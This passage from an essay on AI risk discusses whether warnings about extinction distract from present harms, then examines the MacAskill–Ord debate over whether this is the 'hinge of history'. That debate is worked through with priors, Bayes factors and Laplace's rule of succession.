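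This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a person can rate two worries highly without having to choose between them. A stricter test would give each participant $100 to divide between causes. The participants also answered right after reading, and a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. Hoes is suitably careful, telling the University of Zurich that long-term worries do not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

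O'Sullivan's evidence is about governments, which have to divide their money and time. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. But President Trump had revoked Biden's order almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. Even if talk of extinction has captured legislators' attention, little legislation reflects it so far. The European Union's AI Act, which O'Sullivan also cites, devotes far more text to present uses such as hiring and credit than to the dangers of the largest models. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI, but it has passed no comparable law on superintelligence.

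Even if the warnings were proven to distract people from other problems, they could still be true. The distraction would be a reason to issue them differently or to hire more people. Someone convinced of a serious risk of extinction could equally complain that everything else distracts people from that risk.

### The odds of living in the decisive century

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and some people who worry about AGI agree with him. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, thinks this is very unlikely, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he calls a time influential if a person living then could do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount directly. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer's time would not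 count as influential even if his choices shaped all later history, because he could not have known that they would.

MacAskill's argument starts with a prior, the probability a claim should be given before looking at the specific evidence for it. If civilisation lasts for many centuries, each has a small prior chance of being the most influential. In a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes its expected future at least a million centuries long. Because early centuries may matter more, he counted only the first tenth of them, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000. In the later paper, he counts people instead. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

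Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. A prior of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999, so reaching a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, takes a factor of 99,999 ÷ 9, or about 11,000. MacAskill says that a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3.

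He also thinks the evidence is suspicious, because the early Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and people who lived through the world wars could all have believed they were living at the decisive moment. Suppose people at the decisive moment would certainly see apparent signs of it, and people at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing such signs. Seeing the signs would then multiply the odds of living at that moment by 100, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

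Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, replied in a comment on the post that MacAskill's conclusion depends mostly on his prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. Some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or someone uses AI to lock in the world's values permanently, no later century can be the hinge. Ord therefore asks how likely such an event is in the next century, given that it has not happened so far. For someone who starts with no idea of the chance, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that after *n* periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Human beings have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior is about 1 in 2,000.

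Ord then argues for measuring history in lives instead of years, since more people means more chances for something decisive to happen. About 1 in 20 people who have ever lived are alive now, so the prior rises to about 1 in 20. Ord prefers a variant of Laplace's rule that halves this to 1 in 40.

| Prior | Probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after evidence with a factor of 100 |
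|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, by person | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million | 1 in a million |
| MacAskill, by century | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, by century | 1 in 2,000 | About 220 | About 5% |
| Ord, by person (variant) | 1 in 40 | About 4 | About 72% |
| Ord, by person | 1 in 20 | About 2 | About 84% |

Given the same evidence, one philosopher is almost certain that this is not the hinge and the other is fairly confident that it is. The larger factors are also easier to reach than they look, because the factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Nine trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough for MacAskill's prior by century, and fifteen for his prior by person. But arguments about AI are seldom independent, and ten essays that all assume machines will soon improve themselves provide little more evidence than one.

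MacAskill replied that, under Laplace's rule, the first person who ever lived should have thought there was a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. He added that the result depends heavily on when the counting starts. Starting with the Industrial Revolution instead of the first humans would give this century a prior of about 1 in 5. Finally, he argued that if there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters under the rule, when they should add up to one.

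Ord accepted that the rule does not suit strength or beauty, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from coming later. He uses it only for events that, once they happen, cannot happen again. He also objected that if the prior against a decisive century is as strong as MacAskill says, people can be almost sure that humanity will not die out in the next hundred years, whatever they learn about weapons or viruses. In his view, an assumption about how long civilisation will last should not give anyone that much reassurance. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

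Ord's way of setting the prior seems better for the risk of extinction or permanent dictatorship, because the chance of surviving a century does not depend on how many centuries would follow. MacAskill's argument is stronger on influence, because a century could contain a decisive event that nobody alive could affect, and later people will probably know more. He argues that altruists should therefore consider investing their money for their successors, since at 5% a year it would grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries. This is sensible unless the decisive event comes first, because the successors may then not exist or may have no say.

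AGI could be a turning point even if this century is not the most important in history. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 technologies that had remade economies since farming began, seven of them in the twentieth century. Given that record, expecting another this century requires no unusual evidence. The low probability MacAskill gives is for the much stronger claim that people now alive will settle the whole future. He thinks even a 0.1% chance of that might justify spending significant resources on the work that would matter most if the claim were true.
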